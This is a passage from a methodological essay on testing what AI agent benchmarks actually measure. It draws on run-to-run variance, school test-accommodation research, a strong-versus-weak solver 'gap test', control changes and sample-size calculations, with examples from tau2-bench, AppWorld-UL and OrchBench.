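Someone who compared only the points would think that missing dates troubled the middle model almost four times as much as the strongest one.

Researchers can avoid this by reporting gains in log-odds. In log-odds, the AppWorld-UL gains are still more than twice as large for underspecified and combined tasks as for the other two kinds. But the conversion can mislead when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks. If a model passes half of the tasks 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, its score is 50%. The same one-unit fall in difficulty would raise that score only to 55%, because pass rates this close to 0% or 100% change little.

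The size of a gain also depends on the other obstacles in the task. Suppose the assistant must both ask for the date and apply the policy correctly, and it succeeds at each half the time, independently of the other.

| | Must apply the policy | Policy removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Must ask for the date** | 25% | 50% |
| **Date supplied** | 50% | 100% |

Removing either obstacle alone adds 25 points, but removing both adds 75. The share of the difficulty due to asking therefore depends on the order of removal. It is 25 of the 75 lost points if researchers remove asking first, and 50 if they remove it second. The numbers would be the same if the second obstacle, instead of a policy, were a booking tool that failed half the time.

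Engineers face this problem in ablation studies, where they remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that even a clean ablation measures a part's contribution only on the benchmark tested, and doesn't show that the parts are independent.

Neuroscientists debated a stronger version of the problem in the 1990s. To find the brain areas responsible for a mental process, they compared brain activity during two tasks, only one of which involved that process. This method assumes that adding one process to a task leaves the others unchanged, which is known as pure insertion. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) criticises this assumption. In its experiment, a brain region that responded when people recognised objects responded very differently when they also had to retrieve the object's name, even though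 retrieving a name did not by itself activate the region. According to *Mind the gap*, pure insertion works well for simple perceptual tasks but is hard to achieve in creative problem-solving, where two conditions usually differ in several processes.

Agent tasks are more like creative problem-solving in this respect. An assistant that has to stop and ask for the date may have lost track of a rule by the time the customer replies. Giving it the date would then also help it apply the policy, and the gain in score would include both effects.

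### Failed tasks that pass on a second attempt

Designers may simplify only the tasks that a model failed, since those are the ones they want to explain. If results vary between runs, the score on those tasks will probably rise even if the simplification has no effect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing each of 200 tasks. It fails about 140 of them on the first run. If the designers change those 140 in a way that doesn't make them easier and run them again, the model passes about 42, so its score on the selected tasks rises from 0% to 30%.

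Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified under identical conditions. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results on individual tasks varied much more. One agent passed 34.4% of tasks on an average run, but 52.9% at least once in five tries. These figures imply that about 28% of the tasks it failed on the first try would pass at least once in four more tries, with no change to the task or the agent.

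Variation between runs affects hard tiers too. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems from operations research, reports that one agent solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one of them every time. *Humanity's Last Exam* kept only questions that leading models had failed, yet GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished benchmark and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to noise in the models' answers, and caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

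A model's results can vary between runs even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, is set to zero. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, compares first attempts from two runs at temperature zero under equivalent conditions. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

A model that repeats its answers exactly can still show a false gain on the questions it originally missed. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a small model in several rounds and tested it on 2,340 new programming questions. After the first round, overall accuracy went from 8.3% to 8.7%, but it rose by 3.8 points on the questions the model had originally missed and fell by 37.1 points on those it had originally answered correctly. The untrained model had given identical results when tested twice, so repeating the test unchanged would not have revealed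 this effect. The training had mostly changed which questions the model got right rather than how many, and a small change to the tasks, such as a simplification, could do the same.

### When scores do not rise

Designers can also make the opposite mistake of treating the lack of a gain as proof that a component does nothing. With the probabilities from the earlier example, no gain would lower a designer's confidence from 50% to 33%, a much larger change than a gain produces. But that calculation assumes only a 5% chance that removing an intended obstacle won't raise scores, and in some experiments the chance is far higher.

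A second obstacle may keep the score low even after the simplification removes the first. If the booking tool never works, the assistant scores zero whether or not the request includes the date. If the tool works 10% of the time and the assistant asks for a missing date half the time, including the date raises its score only from 5% to 10%.

Scores may also be too close to zero to change much, as on the long telecom tasks in τ²-bench. If difficulty falls by one unit on the log-odds scale, a score of 1% rises to only 2.7%.

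Small samples can hide even a moderate gain. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations, lists GPT-5's score on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench as 58.0%, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The difference between two independent scores of that precision has a standard error of about 10 points, so a real gain of 10 points would be statistically significant only about one time in six. Comparing the two versions task by task can make the estimate more precise, but 50 tasks is still a small sample.

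The simplification may have failed. If researchers attach a note with the date and the assistant overlooks it, the score won't rise, however hard the missing date made the task. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of studies of moral judgement, gives two similar explanations for a null result. Either the mental process doesn't affect the outcome, or the experimenters didn't succeed in changing the process. Of the 109 results it covers, 51 came from studies that reported no check on whether the process had changed.

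When none of these explanations applies, a null result is informative. If an assistant scores around 50% on several hundred tasks, uses the date from the note, and still does no better, the missing date probably adds little difficulty for that assistant.

### Gains that depend on the model

Both that conclusion and any gain in score would apply only to the assistant tested. Removing the user from the telecom tasks in τ²-bench raised GPT-4.1's score by 18 points, but it could raise GPT-5's by at most about 6, because GPT-5 already scores 93.9% according to Inspect Evals.

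The tasks still require GPT-5 to guide a customer through repairing a phone, but this communication no longer makes them very hard. A component can demand a capability without adding much difficulty if the models tested already have that capability. If validity were judged by how much scores rise on the simplified version, the benchmark would have become less valid as models improved at the skill it was built to measure.

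The effect of supplying the missing facts may also depend on the model and harness, since an agent that asks more questions on its own probably has less to gain from receiving the answers. Chen and colleagues supplied the facts only to GPT-5.5 working as an agent that writes code. When writing code, GPT-5.5 asked 51.0% of the needed questions on underspecified tasks, compared with 37.3% when it called the apps' functions directly. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 61.8% when writing code.

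Human test-takers also differ in how they approach a task, and what a test measures depends partly on their approach. *On interpretation and task selection* notes that noise can disrupt performance on a memory test when people follow one strategy but not when they follow another. Similarly, an assistant that usually guesses the date could gain a lot from a request that states it, while one that always asks would gain little.

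### What a gain can support

Designers can reasonably reply to these objections that a gain shows the component affects the score, which they couldn't have known from their design alone. The missing date, for example, would have no effect if the booking tool showed free seats only on the 14th.

Suppose a designer gives equal weight to three possibilities: the component is inert, hard in the intended way, or hard in an unintended way. The probability of an apparent gain is 5% if the component is inert and, as before, 95% if it is hard in the intended way and 90% if it is hard in an unintended way. Seeing a gain then changes the weights as follows.

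| Possibility | Before the experiment | After a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | 33% | 3% |
| Hard in the intended way | 33% | 50% |
| Hard in an unintended way | 33% | 47% |

The designer has learned a lot about whether the component matters and almost nothing about why.

The size of a gain can also help developers decide what to improve. Barres and colleagues present their experiments on τ²-bench partly as a way to separate failures of reasoning from failures of communication, which they call "a critical bottleneck for current agents". Comparing gains is most useful when the agents start from the same score. Suppose two agents both score 40% with a user, but without a user the first scores 65% and the second 45%. The first loses more points when a user is involved, so its developers have a reason to start by reading its conversations. They may find that it gives customers confusing instructions,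 or that the simulated customer misunderstands its phrasing, which would be a fault in the benchmark.

A score gain on the simplified version that is too large for chance or selection to explain supports the claim that the component affects the scores of the models tested. To support the claim that it does so by demanding C, we need evidence that we would be unlikely to see if the component lowered scores through an unintended obstacle instead.

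The claim that the whole benchmark measures C is even harder to support, because that claim also covers tasks and scoring rules that the experiment did not change. Zhu and colleagues tested two trivial agents on the original τ-bench airline tasks. One did nothing and scored 38%, and the other printed out all the data and scored 40%. Supplying a missing fact might well raise a capable agent's score on those tasks, but agents with no customer service ability would still pass more than a third of them.

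## Comparisons that separate intended from unintended difficulty

School testers check who gains from a simplification as well as how much scores rise. A mathematics test written in English also tests reading. If testers simplify the wording and leave the mathematics alone, pupils still learning English should do better, while fluent pupils should score about the same. If everyone gains equally, the new wording may have made the mathematics easier.

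Sireci, Li and Scarpati call this prediction the interaction hypothesis in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*. An accommodation is a change that helps a particular group take a test, such as simpler wording, a dictionary or extra time. Under the hypothesis, it should raise the scores of only the pupils who need it.

### Simplified language in school tests

In 2001, Abedi and Lord rewrote 20 mathematics items from a national test in simpler English and tested 1,174 eighth-grade pupils in Los Angeles, about 31% of them English learners. Each pupil took ten items in the original wording, the other ten in the simpler wording, and five control items. Sireci and colleagues report that the simplified items were only slightly easier, and that neither the overall gain nor the extra gain for English learners was statistically significant. In separate interviews, 36 pupils preferred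 the simpler wording for six of eight items, so a preference for one version is weak evidence that it will raise scores.

The same review covers a science test taken by about 1,600 eighth-grade pupils, in which simpler wording raised English learners' scores by about 0.20 standard deviations and other pupils' by 0.05. This is the predicted pattern, but the effect is small, and about 1,800 fourth-grade pupils showed no effect. The review also covers a mathematics test taken by 946 pupils, in which simpler wording was the only accommodation that narrowed the gap between English learners and fluent pupils. The gap narrowed because fluent pupils did worse on that version than on any other, while English learners hardly gained. When a gap narrows, researchers therefore have to check that the weaker group improved.

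Sireci and colleagues conclude that the interaction hypothesis is "on shaky ground". Of 14 experiments on pupils with disabilities, they count six that support it, two that partly support it and six that don't. Extra time, for instance, often helps pupils without disabilities too, although it usually helps those with disabilities more. Many testers now use a weaker standard called differential boost, which requires only that the intended group gain more than the others.

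Pupils who aren't English learners also gain from simplification, partly because the groups are crude. *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010), a US Department of Education study of simplified mathematics items, points out that difficult language also holds back pupils who aren't English learners but do badly in English. Comparing English learners with everyone else puts these pupils in the wrong group and makes the difference in gains look smaller. Grouping pupils by how well they read would be better.

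English learners may score lower on a mathematics test because they struggle with its language or because they have learned less mathematics. To separate these causes, Martiniello (2009), in *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners*, compared how difficult fourth-grade mathematics items were for English learners and fluent pupils of equal mathematical ability. The more complex an item's non-mathematical language, the greater its added difficulty for English learners. Diagrams that helped pupils understand the text reduced this effect.

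### Three successful items out of twenty

Noble, Sireci and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Linguistic Simplification of Science Test Items for English Learners*, combined this kind of matching with an experiment. They simplified 20 fifth-grade science items, and scientists checked that the science was no easier. They then tested 310 English learners and 1,580 other pupils. Each pupil answered ten of the items in their original form and the other ten in simplified form. The researchers measured each pupil's science knowledge separately, using six further items on which English learners had scored about as well as other pupils. Within each group, they compared pupils who took the original version of an item with pupils of similar science knowledge who took the simplified version.

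As predicted, three of the 20 changes clearly raised English learners' scores and had a negligible effect on everyone else's. All three added pictures to the answer options. One item asked which object was probably the most flexible: a ceramic dish, a wooden block, a short steel rod or a new rubber hose. English learners often didn't know words such as "ceramic", "rod" and "hose". Changing only an item's wording, such as by replacing rare words, had no effect.

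With 20 items to test, one change might succeed by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for three successes that share the same feature. Some of the other 17 changes may also have helped. Only about 155 English learners took each version of an item, so at a pass rate near 50%, a simple comparison between versions would be uncertain by about 11 points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of five points.

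Test accommodations for English learners have a small average benefit. *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* (Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, 2020) combined 26 studies covering 11,069 English learners and found an average gain of 0.16 standard deviations. Results varied greatly between studies, and no type of accommodation, including simplified English, had an effect that differed reliably from zero. An earlier meta-analysis, *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners* (Li and Suen), found almost the same average gain (0.157), and English proficiency was the only factor that reliably predicted the size of the gain. Rios and colleagues report that pupils with little English gained 0.57 standard deviations in Li and Suen's analysis, as we would expect if language was what held them back. The larger 2020 analysis found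 no reliable difference between proficiency levels.

Both averages test only half of the interaction hypothesis, because they cover only English learners and can't show whether other pupils would have gained just as much.

### When the language is part of the science

Avenia-Tapper and Llosa (2015), in *Construct Relevant or Irrelevant?*, argue that complex language can be relevant to a science test. Nouns such as "evaporation" and "erosion" name processes, which lets pupils discuss how one process affects another. A pupil who can't follow such language may lack part of what a science class teaches. By contrast, knowing the word "refrigerator" isn't part of mathematics, so using it in a mathematics problem can add unintended difficulty.

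In one invented example, a test includes questions about the life cycle of frogs. Children in the countryside see more frogs and tadpoles, so they do better on these questions than city children. Deleting the questions would narrow the gap, but it would also remove something the test is supposed to measure.

A narrower gap therefore shows which skill the obstacle required, but not whether the test should require it. Avenia-Tapper and Llosa would decide that by comparing the language of the test with the language that pupils of that age hear, read and use in science. Similarly, the designers of the airline benchmark could check how often real customers forget to give a date.

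### The gap test for AI benchmarks

School testers remove an obstacle they consider irrelevant and check whether the gap between good and poor readers shrinks. Benchmark designers can run the same comparison on an obstacle they consider relevant. If a missing date makes the airline tasks hard because the assistant has to ask for it, supplying the date should help assistants that are bad at asking much more than those that are good at it, which should narrow the gap between them.

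Two hypothetical assistants differ only in how often they ask for a missing date. The strong one asks 90% of the time and the weak one 40%. Once they have the date, both complete only 60% of the tasks, mainly because the booking tool often breaks.

| | Date missing | Date supplied | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at asking | 54% | 60% | 6 points |
| Weak at asking | 24% | 60% | 36 points |
| **Gap** | **30 points** | **0 points** | |

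Now the designers leave the date out and repair the tool, which had been ruining 35% of the attempts that would otherwise have passed.

| | Tool broken | Tool repaired | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at asking | 54% | 83% | 29 points |
| Weak at asking | 24% | 37% | 13 points |
| **Gap** | **30 points** | **46 points** | |

The average gain is 21 points in both experiments, so the averages alone don't distinguish the intended obstacle from the fault. The gap between assistants does, because it changes in a different direction in each experiment. Supplying the date narrows the gap, since it no longer matters whether an assistant asks. Repairing the tool widens it, since an assistant that asks is now more likely to be able to use the answer.

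#### Independent evidence of who is strong

The test works only if researchers use evidence from outside the benchmark to determine which solver is stronger. Suppose two assistants ask equally often, but one retries when the tool breaks. It scores higher on the airline benchmark, so the designers label it the strong asker. Repairing the tool then shrinks the gap, and they wrongly conclude that the tool's faults tested asking. Removing any cause of a score gap will shrink the gap, so the argument is circular if the labels come from the benchmark.

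A separate measure can be simple. Noble and colleagues used only six items. For the airline benchmark, researchers could give each assistant short hotel booking tasks with a one-page policy and a reliable tool, then count how often it asks for missing details.

The solvers should also be similar in abilities other than asking for missing details. A large model usually beats a small one at asking, reading long documents and recovering from errors. Shortening the airline's policy might help the small model most and shrink the gap, even though the policy has nothing to do with asking. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing models with similar scores on tasks that don't require asking. They can also run one model with and without an instruction to check for missing details, because adding an instruction changes much less than switching models.

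#### Distortion near 0% and 100%

A gap between two assistants can also shrink because scores can't go above 100%. If they score 90% and 60%, and a repair raises each score by two units of log-odds, the new scores are about 99% and 92%. The gap falls from 30 points to 7, although the repair helped both equally in log-odds.

When scores are near zero, the gap can grow even if the obstacle is the intended one. Two assistants that score 5% and 1% are only four points apart, whatever the reason for the difference. If supplying the date raises each one's log-odds by two, their scores become 28% and 7%, a gap of 21 points. Even if the weaker one gained somewhat more in log-odds, it would still fall further behind in points.

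Log-odds help here as they do with single gains, but researchers should also choose tasks and solvers that keep all four scores away from the extremes. When both solvers score nearly 100% on the simplified version, the lack of a gap between them is weak evidence, because almost any simplification that makes a task trivial would also close the gap.

### What happened when OrchBench removed its obstacles

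In *OrchBench*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the gap test on a planning benchmark. A planner receives a job already divided into subtasks, many of which need results from earlier ones. It assigns the subtasks to a team of AI agents and decides which results each agent should pass on and how much to compress them. A simulator then calculates how much information would survive until the end of the job, without any agents doing the work.

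Omitted transfers lower this measure of quality. When a plan does not pass on a result that a subtask needs, the simulator halves the quality of that input and takes the geometric mean of all the input qualities. If one of two perfect inputs is omitted, the quality is √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. This also lowers the quality of later subtasks that depend on this one. Compression lowers quality too, by an amount that depends on the type of result.

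Ren and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, which they describe as a strong and a weak planner, respectively. They re-simulated both models' existing plans with some of the obstacles removed.

| Version | Gemini's quality | Doubao's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 0.690 | 0.443 | 0.247 |
| No penalty for omitted transfers | 0.698 | 0.686 | 0.011 |
| Omitted transfers filled in | 0.697 | 0.663 | 0.035 |
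| Transfers filled in, and no loss from compression | 0.933 | 0.933 | −0.001 |

Removing the penalty raised Doubao's quality by 0.243 and Gemini's by only 0.008. Variation between runs can't explain the difference, because the plans were the same each time and the simulator has no randomness. A ceiling can't explain it either, because both planners were still at about 0.69. The last row is less informative because both planners are close to the maximum of 1.

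In Ren and colleagues' figures, most of the quality gap between Gemini and Doubao came from omitted transfers. Compression made the jobs much harder for both planners but contributed little to the gap. With the transfers filled in, removing the loss from compression raised Gemini's quality by 0.236 and Doubao's by 0.270. Ren and colleagues conclude, however, that transfers and compression together allow the benchmark to distinguish between planners.

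The experiment shows where Doubao lost its points, but it is weaker evidence that those points measure planning. The quality figures for the full benchmark match the main results on jobs with 100 subtasks, where Gemini came first of nine models and Doubao eighth. If the labels "strong" and "weak" rest on those results, the argument is circular. Ren and colleagues also compared simulated scores with the quality of real work by teams of agents, and found a correlation of 0.816 across six models. But Gemini wasn't one of the six, and without Doubao the correlation falls to 0.421.

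The two models also differ in more than planning. On the largest of these jobs, Doubao omitted an average of 22.7 transfers per plan and Gemini 0.07. Doubao may have failed to identify which results the later subtasks needed, or it may have identified them correctly and made mistakes in the required format, a script of general rules that the benchmark expands into individual assignments and transfers. One badly written rule can omit many transfers. Asking both models to list the necessary transfers in plain words would help separate these explanations.

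Another experiment offers some evidence that transfers matter outside the simulator. On 20 tasks, Ren and colleagues used the simulator to choose one missing transfer to add to each plan, if any would help, and left the rest of the plan unchanged. When real agents carried out the plans, the average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. A comparison with randomly added transfers would show whether the gain came from supplying the right information or just from more communication.

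### Control changes

A control change is similar in size to the simplification but leaves the demand on the intended capability the same. A random extra transfer is one example. If the control change raises scores as much as the simplification does, the gain probably comes from something the two changes share.

Writing "on the 14th" into the customer's request removes the need to ask for the date, but it also makes the request longer and the conversation shorter. A good control would make those two changes while still requiring the assistant to ask for the date. For example, the request could state the booking number, which the assistant would otherwise have to look up. If stating the date raises the score by 15 points and stating the booking number raises it by 14, most of the benefit comes from having less to do.

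In school testing, pupils who have a test read aloud to them often get extra time as well, and Sireci and colleagues note that researchers then can't always tell which of the two helped. In the science experiment with about 1,600 eighth-grade pupils, everyone received extra time, whether or not they had a dictionary or simpler wording, so differences between the versions couldn't come from some pupils having longer to finish.

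A control change has to be as disruptive as the simplification. Adding one comma to the request would almost certainly leave the score unchanged, but that result wouldn't help explain the effect of a shorter conversation. Designers can compare the two changes by words changed, steps saved and information supplied. A control will rarely match the simplification on all three, so two imperfect controls are often better than one.

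### Several doses of the obstacle

Designers can also vary how much of the obstacle a task contains, as AgentCE-Bench does with its grid of decoys and empty slots. A theory of why a task is hard should predict both that scores will fall as the obstacle increases and how quickly they will fall.

The strong and weak assistants from the first table can be given requests with up to three missing details. If each assistant asks for each missing detail independently at its usual rate, and completes 60% of tasks when it has all the details, the pass rates should be as follows.

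| Missing details | Strong at asking | Weak at asking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| One | 54% | 24% | 30 points |
| Two | 49% | 10% | 39 points |
| Three | 44% | 4% | 40 points |

As more details are missing, the weak assistant's score should fall quickly and the strong assistant's slowly. If both fall at the same rate, the extra missing details are probably adding some other burden, such as a longer conversation. The gap between their scores barely grows from two missing details to three because the weak assistant is already close to zero, so the tests with fewer missing details are the most informative.

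The exact numbers assume independence, which may be wrong. An assistant that notices one missing detail may look for others and ask for them all in one message. Its score would then fall less steeply, and the transcripts would show why. The policy, the tool and the length of the request should stay the same at every dose. Otherwise, the designers would repeat the mistake of the airline tiers whose policies grew longer as more details went missing.

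### Human solvers

People who already have the intended capability are useful as strong solvers. Experienced airline staff should notice that a date is missing and ask for it, so giving them the date should hardly change their scores. If their scores rise a lot, something other than noticing and asking makes the date hard to get. For example, the simulated customer may give unclear answers, or the chat window may hide them.

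Low scores on both versions would suggest other faults, such as the broken tool, as long as the staff worked under the same conditions as the assistants.

People can also explain what stopped them. Noble and colleagues interviewed fifth-grade English learners about the test items and revised some of the items based on their comments. One of the three successful changes came from these interviews. Models can generate explanations too, but researchers should check those explanations against the record of what the models did.

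As in the Noble study, no person should see both versions of a task, because someone who learns the right date from one will remember it in the other. Some comparisons are easier with AI, because a model without memory between runs can attempt both versions.

### Failure types predicted in advance

Two simplifications that raise scores equally may remove different failures. Before running the experiment, designers can write down which kind of failure should disappear and what should happen to the rest.

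In 25 of the original 100 attempts at the Lisbon task, the assistant failed to ask for the date. If the request names the date and those 25 attempts then go as well as the other 75, the results should change as follows.

| Outcome | Date missing | Predicted with date supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Did not ask for the date | 25 | 0 |
| Booking tool broke | 30 | 40 |
| Misapplied the policy | 10 | 13 |
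| Checker rejected a correct booking | 5 | 7 |
| Passed | 30 | 40 |

The designers should expect more tool failures when the date is supplied, because more attempts will get far enough to use the tool. If the score rises to 40% because the tool breaks less often, but the assistant still books the wrong day in 25 attempts, the gain is as large as predicted but has a different cause.

In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on an agent's harness. Their method uses an AI model to diagnose why an agent fails, then adds components to the harness to prevent those failures. For ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it added three components: skill cards that supplied knowledge to prevent factual errors, checks that blocked certain wrong actions, and a memory that kept the agent from repeating observations. The researchers then removed one component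 at a time and ran the agent on the same 241 tasks.

| Component removed | Matching failure | Tasks with it, full harness | Tasks with it, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill cards | Wrong facts or answers | 4 | 28 |
| Action checks | Actions the checks would block | 0 | 30 |
| Memory | Repeated observations | 14 | 48 |

Each removal lowered the average score by 14 to 20 points. The increase in failures matching the removed component is better evidence of what that component does than the lower score. The middle row is partly true by definition, though, because the agent can't carry out an action the checks block, so the count has to be zero while they are working. A stricter test would also require the other two kinds of failure to stay about the same.

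An increase in failures of the predicted kind doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop in score. Wang and colleagues removed the skill cards, the action checks or the memory, then looked at the tasks that newly ended in a fatal error. Every such task contained the matching failure when they removed the skill cards or the action checks, but some did not when they removed the memory.

A pass rate can understate how often a change to the harness removed an obstacle. In AppWorld, the simulated apps that AppWorld-UL builds on, problems with generating or running commands had blocked a small model on 384 tasks. With the final harness, the model was no longer blocked on 366 of these (95%), but it passed only 216 (56%) and failed the other 150 because of mistakes in the content of its work. The final harness included many changes, and these figures describe their combined effect.

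The reviewers who classify failures should not know which version an attempt came from, just as reviewers should work blind when auditing faulty tasks.

### How many tasks the comparisons need

The gap test compares two gains, so it needs more data than a single score. For n independent tasks with a pass rate of p, the standard error of the score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of a score is 3.5 points. A gain is the difference between two scores, so with separate tasks in each condition its standard error is √2 times as large, or 5 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 10 points either way. A difference between two gains involves four scores, so its standard error is 7.1 points and its margin is about 14 points either way.

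With 200 tasks per condition, the 30-point difference between the gains in the first table would be easy to detect. A true difference of 14 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and a difference would need to be about 20 points to have an 80% chance of doing so. Halving the margin of error from 14 points to 7 takes four times as many tasks, or 800 per condition.

#### Running the same tasks in both versions

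Researchers can reduce the uncertainty in the comparison by giving a model the same tasks with and without the date in the request. Some tasks are easier than others either way, so if the two versions used different tasks, one might contain more of the easy ones by chance.

Suppose 30 of 200 tasks go from fail to pass when researchers supply the date, 10 go from pass to fail, and 160 don't change. The gain is 10 points. Its standard error depends on the tasks that changed:

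√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² / 200) / 200 = 0.031

That gives a margin of about 6 points instead of 10. For the gap test, researchers can subtract the strong assistant's gain from the weak assistant's gain on each task and average the 200 differences. If both assistants' results changed on a similar number of tasks, and independently of each other, the margin for this average would be about 8.5 points instead of 14.

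Using the same tasks for both versions helps more when a model's results on each task are consistent across runs. If a model had a 50% chance of passing each task on every run, its results on the two versions would be unrelated, and using the same tasks wouldn't help. Running each version five times, however, would reduce the margin for a gain in this example from 10 points to 4.4.

Extra runs can't replace extra tasks, however. Five runs on each of 40 tasks show how the model does on those 40, which may not represent the whole benchmark. Similarly, 200 tasks made from 20 templates may represent only those templates. If tasks from the same template tend to pass or fail together, researchers should calculate the uncertainty from differences between templates, and the margins will be wider than these formulas give.

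### A full design for the flight-change tasks

To test whether their tasks are hard because they require asking for missing details, the airline benchmark's designers would first repair the booking tool and the checker and cut the policy to five pages, so that other obstacles don't hide the effect of asking. They would write 200 different flight-change requests and vary which detail is missing, so that no one stock question always works.

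The designers would choose four assistants based on their performance on a separate set of hotel bookings, half with a missing detail and half complete. Two should be strong askers, meaning they ask about missing details without asking the customer unnecessary questions, and two should be weak. All four should have similar scores on the complete bookings. The designers shouldn't match them on the complete flight requests, because that would guarantee that the gap closes in the simplified version. One strong asker and one weak asker could be the same model with and without an instruction to check for missing details.

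Each assistant would attempt every request five times in each of five versions:

- The full version leaves out one detail.
- The simplified version states that detail in the request.
- The control version still leaves it out but states the booking number.
- The higher dose leaves out two details.
- In the version with a silent customer, one detail is missing and the customer refuses to supply it.

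This comes to 20,000 runs. The limits, tools and scoring rule would stay the same throughout. Ten experienced airline employees would each attempt 40 requests, half in the full version and half in the simplified one, without seeing any request twice.

Before the first run, the designers would publish their predictions and the results that would count against them.

| Comparison | Prediction if asking is the obstacle | Result that would count against the designers |
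|---|---|---|
| Missing detail supplied | Weak askers gain much more than strong ones | Both gain about the same, or strong askers gain more |
| Booking number supplied | Scores hardly change | Scores rise about as much as when the missing detail is supplied |
| Two details missing | Weak askers lose more than strong ones | Both lose about the same, or neither loses anything |
| Silent customer | Almost every attempt fails | Many attempts still pass |
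| Types of failure | Failures from not asking disappear, and other types become slightly more common | Other types account for most of the gain |
| Airline employees | High scores on both versions | A large gain when the detail is supplied |

The version with a silent customer rules out the possibility that the assistant finds the answer elsewhere, and the control version rules out the possibility that scores rise because conversations are shorter. The main result is how much more weak askers gain than strong ones when the detail is supplied. If the designers expect a 30-point gap between the two groups on the full version, they might require supplying the detail to close at least half of it, so weak askers would have to gain at least 15 points more than strong ones.

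If the difference is 12 points, with a margin of 8 either way, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20 points, so the designers would need more tasks to decide. If the difference is 3 points with the same margin, the true value is plausibly no more than 11. The designers should then withdraw the claim that asking is what makes their tasks hard, provided the scores are well away from 0% and 100% and the separate hotel test correctly identified which assistants ask more.
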